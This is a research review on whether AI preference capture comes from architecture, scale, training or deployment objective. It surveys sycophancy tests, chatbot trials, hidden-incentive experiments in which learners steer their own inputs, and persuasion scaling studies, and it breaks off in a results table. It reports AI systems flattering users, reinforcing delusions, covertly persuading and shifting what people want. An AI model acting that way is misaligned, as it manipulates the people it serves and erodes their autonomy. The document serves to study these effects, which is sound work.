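# Does architecture, scale, training or deployment objective cause AI systems to capture people's preferences? Controlled comparisons and their limits

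## What preference capture is and how a controlled comparison assigns a cause

Preference capture occurs when an AI system changes what people want or approve of, in a direction that the system's objective rewards. The objective is the quantity that the system's builders or operators have it raise, such as clicks, sales or good ratings. Researchers have long studied such changes in recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post a person sees next, and now also study them in chatbots. Some suspect that the cause is the form of the network or the way it learns, while others suspect its size, its training, or the goal that the operator gives it.

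Suppose an assistant earns reward whenever a user clicks a thumbs-up. A man asks it whether he was right to skip his brother's wedding. Replies that take his side get the most thumbs-up clicks, so over time the assistant takes his side more often. After some months, he has come to want such answers. He finds friends who question him tiresome, brings more of his troubles to the assistant, and clicks the thumbs-up more often. The assistant has changed what he wants, and this change increases the thumbs-up count, as the operator intended.

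The closest experimental evidence for this story comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none, and the chatbot groups discussed personal problems in twelve sessions over three weeks. Most people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than an AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the affirming chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers wrote the affirming style into the chatbot's instructions, so the study did not test a system that benefits from users' approval.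 *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) covers a different part of the chain, why an operator might reward such a style. In that experiment, people rated their likelihood of using a model again 13% higher after it had flattered them.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a trial conducted with OpenAI, has the same gap. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could pick both). The rise came in the groups that had personal or open-ended conversations, and the group that kept to impersonal topics changed little. The trial is good evidence that preferences changed, but not yet evidence of capture, because it never varied the system's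 objective and so could not show whether the change followed it.

The phrase "preference capture" has no settled definition, and related terms mean different things. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses "induced preference shifts" for cases in which a recommender gains an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" for cases in which a system's own objectives become encoded in its users' preferences. Writers on welfare use "laundering" for something close to the opposite, filtering out bad preferences before counting the rest. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, based partly on which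 preferences people would want to have and on how the change came about. Philosophers still debate which changes are legitimate, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes.

The working definition used here does not require harm. A language app that earns money per lesson and gives people a real desire to learn Portuguese has also captured their preferences. An experiment can show what caused a change in preferences, but not whether the change was bad.

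### Learning, persuasion and sycophancy

People's preferences change all the time, often with a machine involved. Someone who cooks with an AI assistant's help may come to love fermented cabbage. If eating pizza would have served the assistant's objective just as well, this is ordinary learning. In a case of capture, reversing that objective should reverse the change, or at least stop it.

Persuasion about facts is also distinct from preference capture, which in the strict sense concerns changes in tastes or values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing it, she may drop the preference, though she cares about her teeth as much as before. Richard Jeffrey modelled such cases with the formula U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X), which means that once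 a person accepts that A is true, she values X as she previously valued X and A together. Her ranking of complete possible worlds stays the same. By contrast, when someone tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another, her taste changes and her beliefs don't have to. A chatbot that sells a man a supplement by telling him it cures colds has changed his beliefs rather than his tastes or values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses separate mathematical variables for preferences and beliefs, and measures a system's influence as the distance between the preferences it produces and those that a baseline system would have produced.

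In practice, it is hard to tell a change in preferences from a change in beliefs. In two laboratory experiments by Shi and colleagues, people talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group chose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5% of the other group. But the AI group had also raised its rating of the AI's emotional support by about one point. Some of the shift, perhaps most of it, may have come from people learning that the AI was better than they had expected. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction and fashion fit a model in which tastes stay fixed while information and prices change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that models of belief change can explain so much. Still, to rule out their explanation, a study has to ask people what they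 believe as well as record what they choose.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. It is a trait of the model's replies, whereas capture happens to people. A model can flatter a user for years without altering what he wants, and a video feed can shorten people's patience for long films without a word of flattery. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) makes the difference easy to see in symbols. It treats resistance to pressure as one of two requirements on a model that is not sycophantic (the other is responding to evidence), and defines it as

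π(· | P_j, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q) for every pressure level j > 0.

π is the model's distribution over answers, Q the question, C the evidence in the prompt, and P_j an assertion of authority at level j. The equation holds when adding the assertion does not change that distribution. Every symbol describes the model or its input, and none represents what the user wants afterwards.

### The direction problem

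The usual tests of sycophancy share this feature. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, run three of them:

- **SycEval** asks a mathematical or medical question, then pushes back on the model's answer in four escalating steps, the last of which brings in citations. A change from a right answer to a wrong one counts as "regressive" sycophancy.
- **The opinion test of Perez and colleagues** opens with a user's biography and beliefs, then asks the model to take one of two sides on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the rate at which it takes the user's side.
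- **ELEPHANT** uses open-ended requests for advice, among them posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A judging model marks whether the reply validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

In all three, the user's side is fixed text and the researcher scores the model, so they measure how the user influences the model, whereas capture is the system influencing the user. This direction problem affects most of the evidence on what causes capture, because testing a model on fixed prompts costs less than following people for weeks.

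A person's influence on a chatbot can differ greatly from the chatbot's influence on the person, even within one conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes a loop in which a chatbot validates a user's false belief, the user returns with more conviction, and the conversation so far shapes the chatbot's next reply. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) estimated the parts of such a loop from 390,447 messages in the chat logs of nineteen people, drawn largely from a support group for those who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A delusional message from the human had a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than one from the chatbot had on the human (5.68 against 1.25 in log-odds, a scale for comparing probabilities). The human's effect also faded faster, with a half-life of 0.46 turns against 0.81, so after about two turns the chatbot's effect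 was larger. The study concerns beliefs in an unusual group of people who were not randomly assigned their chatbots, but it gives little reason to infer the size of one influence from the other.

A sycophancy score is therefore a proxy for one route to capture, the one in the wedding example, where rewarding a system for approval produces validating replies and those replies give people a taste for validation. The score measures how validating the replies are, but not how much they change anyone. It also misses any route that doesn't involve agreement, such as a feed that trains people to prefer short clips.

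### Four candidate causes and the stages of training

Architecture is the structure of the network. Most language models are transformers, which look back over all the earlier text to produce the next piece, while a state-space model carries forward a compressed running summary. Architecture does not include the wider learning set-up, such as whether a system learns from single replies or from months of a user's behaviour. Scale covers the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the amount of training text, and the computation these require. The deployment objective is what the operator has the system pursue in use, such as engagement, approval, sales or accuracy.

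Training has several stages. During pretraining, the network adjusts its parameters to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. For example, Yang and colleagues had to filter out outputs in which the model had made up its own questions, a problem particularly common with base models. Some developers add mid-training on a smaller and cleaner mix of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and trains the model on example prompts with good responses.

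The next stage is preference optimisation, in which developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better, and train the model to produce responses more like the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model learns by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. All training after the base model is called post-training, and a copy of the weights saved at any point in training is called a checkpoint.

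Training and deployment objective can overlap. For example, an operator who collects users' thumbs-up ratings and uses them in the next round of preference optimisation turns a deployment objective into training data.

### Changing one thing at a time

Let Y be the outcome of interest, say how much more people want validation after a month with a system than before. Write it as a function of the candidate causes:

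Y(architecture, scale, training, objective).

A controlled comparison changes one argument, keeps the other three and takes the difference. The effect of rewarding approval instead of accuracy, for a given architecture a, scale s and training t, is

Y(a, s, t, approval) − Y(a, s, t, accuracy).

If two conditions differ in only one factor, that factor must account for any difference in the outcome. Researchers can't observe the same person under both conditions over the same month, so they assign people to conditions at random, which makes the groups alike on average, and then compare the groups' average outcomes. Tests of models are simpler because researchers can give both versions identical prompts. The outcome in those tests is usually a sycophancy score, which is a proxy for preference capture, so the comparison identifies a cause of the difference in scores, not necessarily a cause of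 capture.

The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues is this kind of comparison. All its chatbots ran on the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so architecture, scale and training did not vary, and the 0.37-point difference must come from how the researchers made the chatbots reply.

A confound is a difference between two conditions, other than the factor under study, that could explain the result. In the same study, the researchers made GPT-4o sycophantic with an instruction alone, but to make it neutral they sent each reply through a second call to a language model, which removed validating phrases. This rewriting is a possible confound because it could have changed the length or warmth of the replies as well as their stance. The researchers gave all the chatbots the same instructions on tone and format, and confirmed with benchmarks, a judging model and participants' own ratings that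 each behaved as intended. These steps reduce the concern but don't eliminate it. Commercial products are harder to compare because they may also differ in their interface, which Kanwal and Tran treat as a source of influence separate from anything the AI has learned.

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component and keeps the rest the same, to see what that component contributes. Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the human from their statistical model of the chat logs, refitted the model, and found that it fit the data much worse (a log-likelihood of −130,193, against −128,699 for the full model). They acknowledge that an unobserved confound could still be affecting the result. For example, a run of sleepless nights might increase delusional talk on both sides of the conversation.

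An interaction is the case in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Shi and colleagues found one in their laboratory experiments. Among people who had asked for an AI partner, those who got one rated its empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human. Among people who had asked for a human, the AI had no reliable advantage in empathy. "The effect of an AI partner" is then not one number. The same can happen with the causes of capture. If post-training changes large models more than small ones, then

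Y(a, large, post-trained, o) − Y(a, large, base, o) ≠ Y(a, small, post-trained, o) − Y(a, small, base, o),

where o is the shared objective, and it becomes unclear how much of the outcome to credit to size and how much to post-training.

Each of the four explanations calls for a different controlled comparison. To test architecture, researchers train networks of different forms on the same text with matched compute, meaning the same number of arithmetic operations; to test the learning set-up, they change whether a system can gain by altering its users' opinions, a condition that *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) analyses theoretically. To test scale, they apply one training recipe to models of several sizes and give them all the same test, a practice that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces to early evaluations written by language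 models. To test training, they score successive checkpoints of one model, as Yang and colleagues do with three model families whose checkpoints are public. To test the deployment objective, they keep the model fixed and change its objective in use, either through its instructions or, as in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by adding small vectors to the network's internal activity while it runs.

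## The case for architecture and the learning set-up

Suppose a news site runs a program that predicts which article each visitor will click, and its engineers judge the program by its accuracy. The program can raise its accuracy either by getting better at predicting visitors or by making them easier to predict. If it shows a mild football fan almost nothing but football for a year, he may end up clicking on nothing else.

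Some researchers think capture comes from how a system learns. They argue that if a system can get better results by changing its users, and its training picks up the improvement, it will tend to change them, whatever its architecture or its builders' intentions. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes this case for recommenders, which can do their job better by making their users more predictable. The argument extends to chatbots that learn from human ratings, because they can get better ratings by changing what the raters like.

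In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing how a program learns can lead it to gain by altering its surroundings. They changed the learning method and kept the scoring rule the same.

### Incentives that training can hide

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that a program causes in its own future inputs. A recommender can change who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or it can change what a given reader is interested in. Only the second is preference capture, since an audience can become more extreme without any one person changing. Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision alarm that works well changes its future data by preventing collisions.

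An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the program's score. It is *revealed* if the program, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* if it would not. It is *pursued* if the program actually behaves that way. Suppose the news site's program learns from each click separately. Steering a reader towards football may bring more clicks months later, but training never connects those clicks with the earlier articles, so the incentive is present but hidden.

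A program may also fail to pursue an incentive that its training reveals, perhaps because steering users is too hard to learn. If a realistic recommender did not steer its users, nobody could be sure why. The researchers therefore built two problems, which they call unit tests, that were simple enough that they could expect a program to pursue any incentive its training revealed.

In the supervised learning test, the program guesses two random numbers at every step:

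y₁ ~ N(0, sσ²) and y₂ ~ N(0, 1),

where s = 0 if the previous guess for y₂ was above 0.5, and s = 1 otherwise. N(0, v) is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, and the program's loss is its squared error. The best guess for each number, taken alone, is 0. But a guess above 0.5 for y₂ removes all the variation from y₁ at the next step, so that a guess of 0 for y₁ is then exactly right. The cost is small. At the threshold, the expected squared error on y₂ rises from 1 to 1.25, while the later saving on y₁ is σ². Over the two steps together, the trick pays whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

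Ordinary training by gradient descent adjusts the guesses after each step to reduce that step's error, without rewarding guesses that reduce later errors. Programs trained this way passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many copies of the learner side by side. Every T steps, it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth of the copies with the best-scoring fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The outer loop also scored copies by squared error, but because it did so only every T steps, a copy that had guessed high for y₂ could have a lower error on y₁ by the time it was scored. With large populations, the programs often learned to guess above 0.5.

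### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays each round against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives half a point more in the current round. But a program that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating therefore gives up reward now for more later, much like steering a reader today to get more clicks tomorrow. The researchers trained the program with REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them, and set it to count only the immediate reward. If the program learns as intended, it should defect.

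Without an outer loop, the program defected. With population-based training as the outer loop, programs often cooperated, especially when populations were large (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000) and the intervals between rounds of copying were short.

In one of two control experiments, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, which maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. It therefore doesn't depend on copying the best performers, and an outer loop that adds up rewards over more than one step is enough.

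Yet population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1. Suppose five learners are all cooperating and each earns 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. The outer loop then overwrites the original with the copy and the cycle repeats, so defection never spreads beyond two of the five learners.

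The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, again counting only immediate rewards. If the program had cooperated and defected equally often beforehand, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would learn to defect. But a program that mostly repeats itself tends to cooperate after cooperating, for 0, and to defect after defecting, for −1/2. The two estimates can then stay close together, and cooperation can persist. In 3 of the first 5 runs, the program went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time, and it failed the test in 10 of all 30 runs. Runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000 still showed the behaviour. However, the program always learned to defect unless the researchers arranged a special start, with a cooperative opening state and an invented memory of a defection that went badly.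 The control shows that a short-sighted learner can fail without an outer loop, but it is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the baseline level in both unit tests, though cooperation still reached 20% with 10 learners and T = 1. Swapping also prevented every failure in the Q-learning runs.

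### A simulated recommender

The researchers then built a small model of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender put an article at the top of the page, that type of user became more interested in its topic, and their loyalty to the site changed in proportion to their interest. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units learned to predict clicks. They ran 20 trials, using the same random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance events) with and without population-based training. The outer loop replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate ones but did not vary their settings.

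With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and the interests moved further from where they had started. When the researchers compared learners with the same accuracy, the outer loop was associated with more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less drift below it. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

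Krueger and colleagues wrote the drift into the simulator. Showing an article always increased interest in its topic, so these users would have changed under any recommender. The researchers accept this, and reply that their point is the increase in drift when an outer loop reveals the incentive. The experiment supports that claim, because both conditions used the same simulated users and differed only in the outer loop. It doesn't show that real readers change in this way. The comparison at the 60% accuracy threshold is weaker evidence than the overall difference, because accuracy is partly a result of drift, so comparing learners at equal accuracy undoes some of the matching. The results held only when the user types started out roughly equal in number and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

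Context swapping did not help in the recommender experiment, the one that most resembles preference capture. As the copies of the site drifted apart, their audiences needed different predictions, so a learner that moved between them may have had no single good strategy. Swapping slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and had no significant effect on drift when there was one.

These findings matter for the common safeguard of training recommenders only on short-term outcomes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that training for long-term outcomes gives a system a direct incentive to make its users easier to satisfy. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that short horizons should, in theory, prevent a system from learning to influence users, because people's tastes change too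 slowly for the effect to show in that time. Krueger and colleagues' work suggests that this protection can fail if something outside the learner selects for later outcomes.

A company might train its chatbot on single replies but, every three months, keep whichever version has retained the most users. Its product decisions would then form an outer loop. We don't know whether such a loop is strong enough to matter. The unit tests mostly needed large populations and frequent copying, and a company that compares four versions a quarter has neither. But its versions may already differ in ways that affect retention, whereas the simulated learners started with no information about their users.

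The process would also be hard to detect. *Solutions to preference manipulation* points out that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, better predictions could mean that it has learned about them, that they have changed on their own, or that it has changed them. The simulator avoids this problem because it records every user's interests directly.

### Why the form of the network might matter

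None of these results required a particular kind of network. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner consisted of a single number that set the probability of defecting. This suggests that the learning set-up is a cause, but it does not rule out a contribution from network architecture, particularly in language models, where the network determines how a user's words affect the answer.

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) traced that route in three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of many sub-networks, called experts. When a user stated an opinion, a few attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, carried much of its effect on the answer. The study selected eight heads in OLMoE, ten in Qwen and thirteen in Granite. A pure state-space model has no attention heads, so it can use the opinion only if its running summary of the conversation retains it. The opinion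 might therefore have less influence on its answer.

A model that follows the prompt closely and remembers less might be easier for a confident user to sway, and architecture may affect both traits. In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) gave 20 tests of hallucination, the production of false or unsupported text, to attention-based models, recurrent models (including state-space models) and hybrids of the two. In one test, models had to complete a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, and models that rely on memory tend to give the familiar ending instead. FalconMamba, a state-space model, scored 58.8 on this test, against 38.9 for the transformer Falcon. On questions about obscure facts, FalconMamba scored 0.7 and Falcon 17.5.

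But Huang and colleagues compared finished models that differed in their training as well as their architecture. Mamba and Pythia, each trained on 300 billion tokens, did not show the same split. The researchers suspect that the pattern appears only with more training data, since the other models were trained on over a trillion tokens. The results also don't rule out that the differences between the larger models came from their training rather than their architecture.

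### What "matched" means

A fair comparison of architectures should train both networks on the same text, in the same order, with the same amount of compute. Order matters because what a network learns from a passage depends on what it has already learned. The networks should also share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, or the same passage will give them different prediction problems. Researchers should put equal effort into tuning each network, because a new design run on an old design's settings may do badly because of the settings rather than the architecture.

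Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) met the requirements on text, order and tokeniser in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a transformer, a Mamba state-space model and an RWKV recurrent network on the same sequences at the same steps, with six random seeds for each. The models had 160, 130 and 169 million parameters respectively, so training on the same text did not mean using the same amount of computation.

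Tuning is harder to equalise. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports the perplexity of several models trained on 300 billion tokens of a text collection called the Pile. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Mamba-2, a state-space model with 2.7 billion parameters, reached 6.09 and beat Pythia-6.9B, a transformer more than twice its size. But a transformer trained with a different recipe reached 6.13, so Mamba-2 was only slightly better than that model.

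Even a careful experimenter has to choose what to match. A standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two networks with equal N and D therefore have roughly equal compute, but one may still predict text better. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compared Olmo 3, a transformer, with a version in which recurrent layers replaced three-quarters of the attention layers. Both had about 7 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and matched its score on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions, with 49% fewer.

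Which hybrid checkpoint to compare with the finished transformer depends on the question. For equal compute, it is the finished hybrid. For equal loss, it is the hybrid at about 3.9 trillion tokens, and for equal exam performance, the hybrid at about 3.1 trillion. If the finished hybrid turned out to be less sycophantic, a comparison at equal compute would point to architecture as the cause. The difference might disappear at equal exam performance, if it arose because the hybrid had learned more from the same text. Both results could be correct, because architecture affects how much a model learns from its training text.

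This discrepancy may grow with size. Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models under fully matched conditions and fitted the equation

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss and E is the part that no amount of training removes. With the exponents fixed at 0.22, the coefficient B, which reflects how much data a model needs, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. From their fits, they project that a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

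Matching parameter counts can also force models to differ in depth. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter transformer had 32 layers and the Mamba model of the same size had 56, because two Mamba layers hold about as many parameters as one transformer block. For mixture-of-experts models, "equal parameters" is ambiguous because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Experiments that vary this active share cannot hold total parameters, compute and training tokens constant together. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) held total parameters at 6.52 billion and kept compute fixed, so raising the active share from 9% to 20% cut the number of training tokens from 605 billion to 316 billion.

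### What the existing pairs measure

No published study appears to have compared the sycophancy or persuasiveness of two architectures trained on the same data. Claims about architecture and sycophancy rest on comparisons of models that differ in many other ways. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models and found that arguing with a model produced much more sycophancy than asking its opinion, with sycophancy becoming the most common result for 11 of them. The paper takes the two exceptions as a sign that training choices matter and architectural limits do not. That may be true, but the models did not share training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

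*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) has the same difficulty in the opposite direction. It compared two ways of predicting sycophancy in reasoning models: from their internal activity and from their text alone. Internal activity worked better by 15.2 percentage points for a Llama model, while text worked better by 8.7 points for Falcon-H1R, a hybrid. The paper describes the Llama result as a feature of "this architecture", although the two models come from different developers. Adding model families doesn't remove the confound if each family has its own training recipe.

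Studies that match models more closely mostly measure how well they predict text, and architectures look very similar on that measure. In the experiment by Michaelov and colleagues, the three kinds of network gave words probabilities that correlated at 0.93 or above from training step 80 onwards. Simple properties, such as how common a word is and which words usually precede it, explained up to 98% of the variation. But the networks were small and trained on only about two billion tokens, and the test used ordinary sentences. Models that make very similar predictions on such sentences could still differ in whether they tell a user that he is wrong.

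Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, make a stronger claim of similarity on weaker evidence. They extracted features, patterns of activity that ideally each represent one concept, from a Mamba and a Pythia model, and matched each Mamba feature with the Pythia feature that overlapped with it most. They counted 99.98% of the Mamba features as "aligned", but they chose the threshold for alignment, an overlap of 0.35, after seeing the data. An overlap of 1 would mean that two features are active on exactly the same tokens, and the highest overlap they found was only 0.41. They also had no baseline for how much overlap would arise by chance, and the two models differed in size.

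Diffusion models, which fill in a whole reply over many passes instead of writing from left to right, allow another comparison. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights Dream started from, and LLaDA-8B with the similarly built LLaMA-3-8B. One of its tests comes fairly close to measuring sycophancy, because it asks about things that do not exist and records whether the model answers as if they did. Dream did so 98.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for Qwen, and LLaDA did so 87.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for LLaMA. But the questions contain no opinion for the model to agree with, so it may fail because it lacks knowledge. Guo and Tan also acknowledge that turning a model into a diffusion model requires further training, which changes what it knows.

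Piskorz et al. (2025) used the same pairs to study how models learn from examples in a prompt, and found that the diffusion models were less biased toward recent text. If that carried over to conversation, an opinion at the end of a user's message might influence these models less, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The two Olmo models remain the best candidates for a direct test. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the two models' predictions one token at a time. The hybrid predicted most kinds of word better, and in specially written tests it was better at keeping track of which person had which role or attribute. Its advantage nearly vanished where the next words repeated an earlier passage, and the transformer was better at choosing closing brackets. Echoing a user's stated answer is partly repetition, so these results give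 no strong reason to expect either model to echo more.

The results after post-training are more suggestive. Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid on the same instruction examples and preference pairs as Olmo 3. On AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge rates replies, preference optimisation raised Olmo 3's score from 21.8 to 43.3 and the hybrid's from 25.6 to 56.3. Yet the hybrid then scored 10.2 on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 20.4 for Olmo 3. The same preference data may have moved the hybrid architecture further than Olmo 3's towards replies that the judge rates highly.

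However, a good reply is not necessarily a flattering one, and the two models differed in more than architecture. An earlier stage of the hybrid's post-training used different reasoning examples and added data on using tools, and its mid-training batches were twice as large. Its scores also depended heavily on software settings. Merrill and colleagues say they did not examine how the change of architecture affects safety. The weights of both models are public, so anyone could run SycEval, ELEPHANT and the opinion test on them without training a new model.

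## The case for scale: one recipe applied to models of different sizes

Language models that are larger and trained on more text predict the next word better, and usually write better code and answer more exam questions correctly. In the equation that Merrill and colleagues fitted to their transformers and hybrids, loss falls smoothly as parameters and training tokens increase. Researchers who suspect that scale causes capture expect a system's influence over people to grow in much the same way. Changing someone's mind requires knowing the subject and answering their actual objection, and larger models tend to do both better.

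Using a larger model could increase a system's influence on what people want, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a shoe shop's chat assistant earns a commission on expensive pairs, and the shop replaces the model behind it with one a hundred times larger but keeps the instructions and the commission the same. If size makes a model more persuasive, more customers will come to want the expensive shoes.

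### Early results on sycophancy

The first evidence came from Perez and colleagues (2022), who devised the opinion test described earlier. They found that larger Anthropic models, up to 52 billion parameters, agreed with users more. This was true even of models that had not yet gone through RLHF.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave the same test to Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on instructions raised agreement by 26.0%, nearly as much as scaling it up to 540 billion parameters. The researchers saw no clear reason for the effect of size, but they suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. If so, the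 trend partly reflects better reading comprehension.

The instruction-tuned models also rejected plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, almost every time, though the smallest did somewhat worse. When a supposed professor of mathematics endorsed the sum, models of every size tended to agree. The larger models mostly stopped doing this after a short round of extra training on examples in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion. After the same training, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with every false sum, perhaps because it was too small to tell which claims were true.

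The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted the result for base models, because a base model continues a transcript and nothing in the transcript indicates that the assistant shares the user's views. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the blogger put the questions about language research to OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy and no increase with size. For example, the model davinci gave the user's answer an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. Two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models were sycophantic. A co-author of the original study suggested that the two analyses had scored answers differently, and a reader noticed a difference in the last words of the prompt, but correcting for either changed little.

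PaLM's base models did become more sycophantic with size, so the trend seems to depend on the model family, perhaps because their pretraining data differed. All these tests also have the direction problem, which persuasion experiments avoid.

### Ten models with the same tuning

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank so sharply with size that the largest models barely beat models a tenth as big. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from staying on topic and writing coherently, which most models beyond a certain size can do.

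A model that only writes a message can't answer objections, however, and larger models might gain more from being able to reply. Hackenburg, Tappin and mostly new co-authors tested conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Across its three experiments, which used 19 models and 707 political positions, 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times.

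One of the positions was that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with a model that had instructions to win them over to the position without revealing that aim. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People in the control group had no persuasive conversation, and mostly chatted with GPT-4o about something like dogs or office work. Everyone then rated the position again. The effect of a model m is

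effect(m) = average rating after talking to m − average rating in the control group,

adjusted for people's first ratings. The control group is necessary because people's answers can drift when they face the same question twice.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had to separate size from post-training. Two commercial models of different sizes have usually gone through different post-training as well, and the companies rarely publish the details. The researchers therefore took ten open base models, seven from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family and three from Meta's Llama 3, and fine-tuned each on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. They removed refusals from this material so that the models would follow instructions more readily. These were the results in the first experiment:

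| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 1.24 |
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 25.9 | 1.68 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 | 2.4 | 57.6 | 3.07 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 4 | 168 | 5.44 |
| Qwen1.5 | 14 | 4 | 336 | 4.89 |
| Qwen1.5 | 32 | 4 | 768 | 7.35 |
| Qwen1.5 | 72 | 3 | 1,296 | 6.26 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 15 | 720 | 5.24 |
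| Llama 3 | 70 | 15 | 6,300 | 7.95 |
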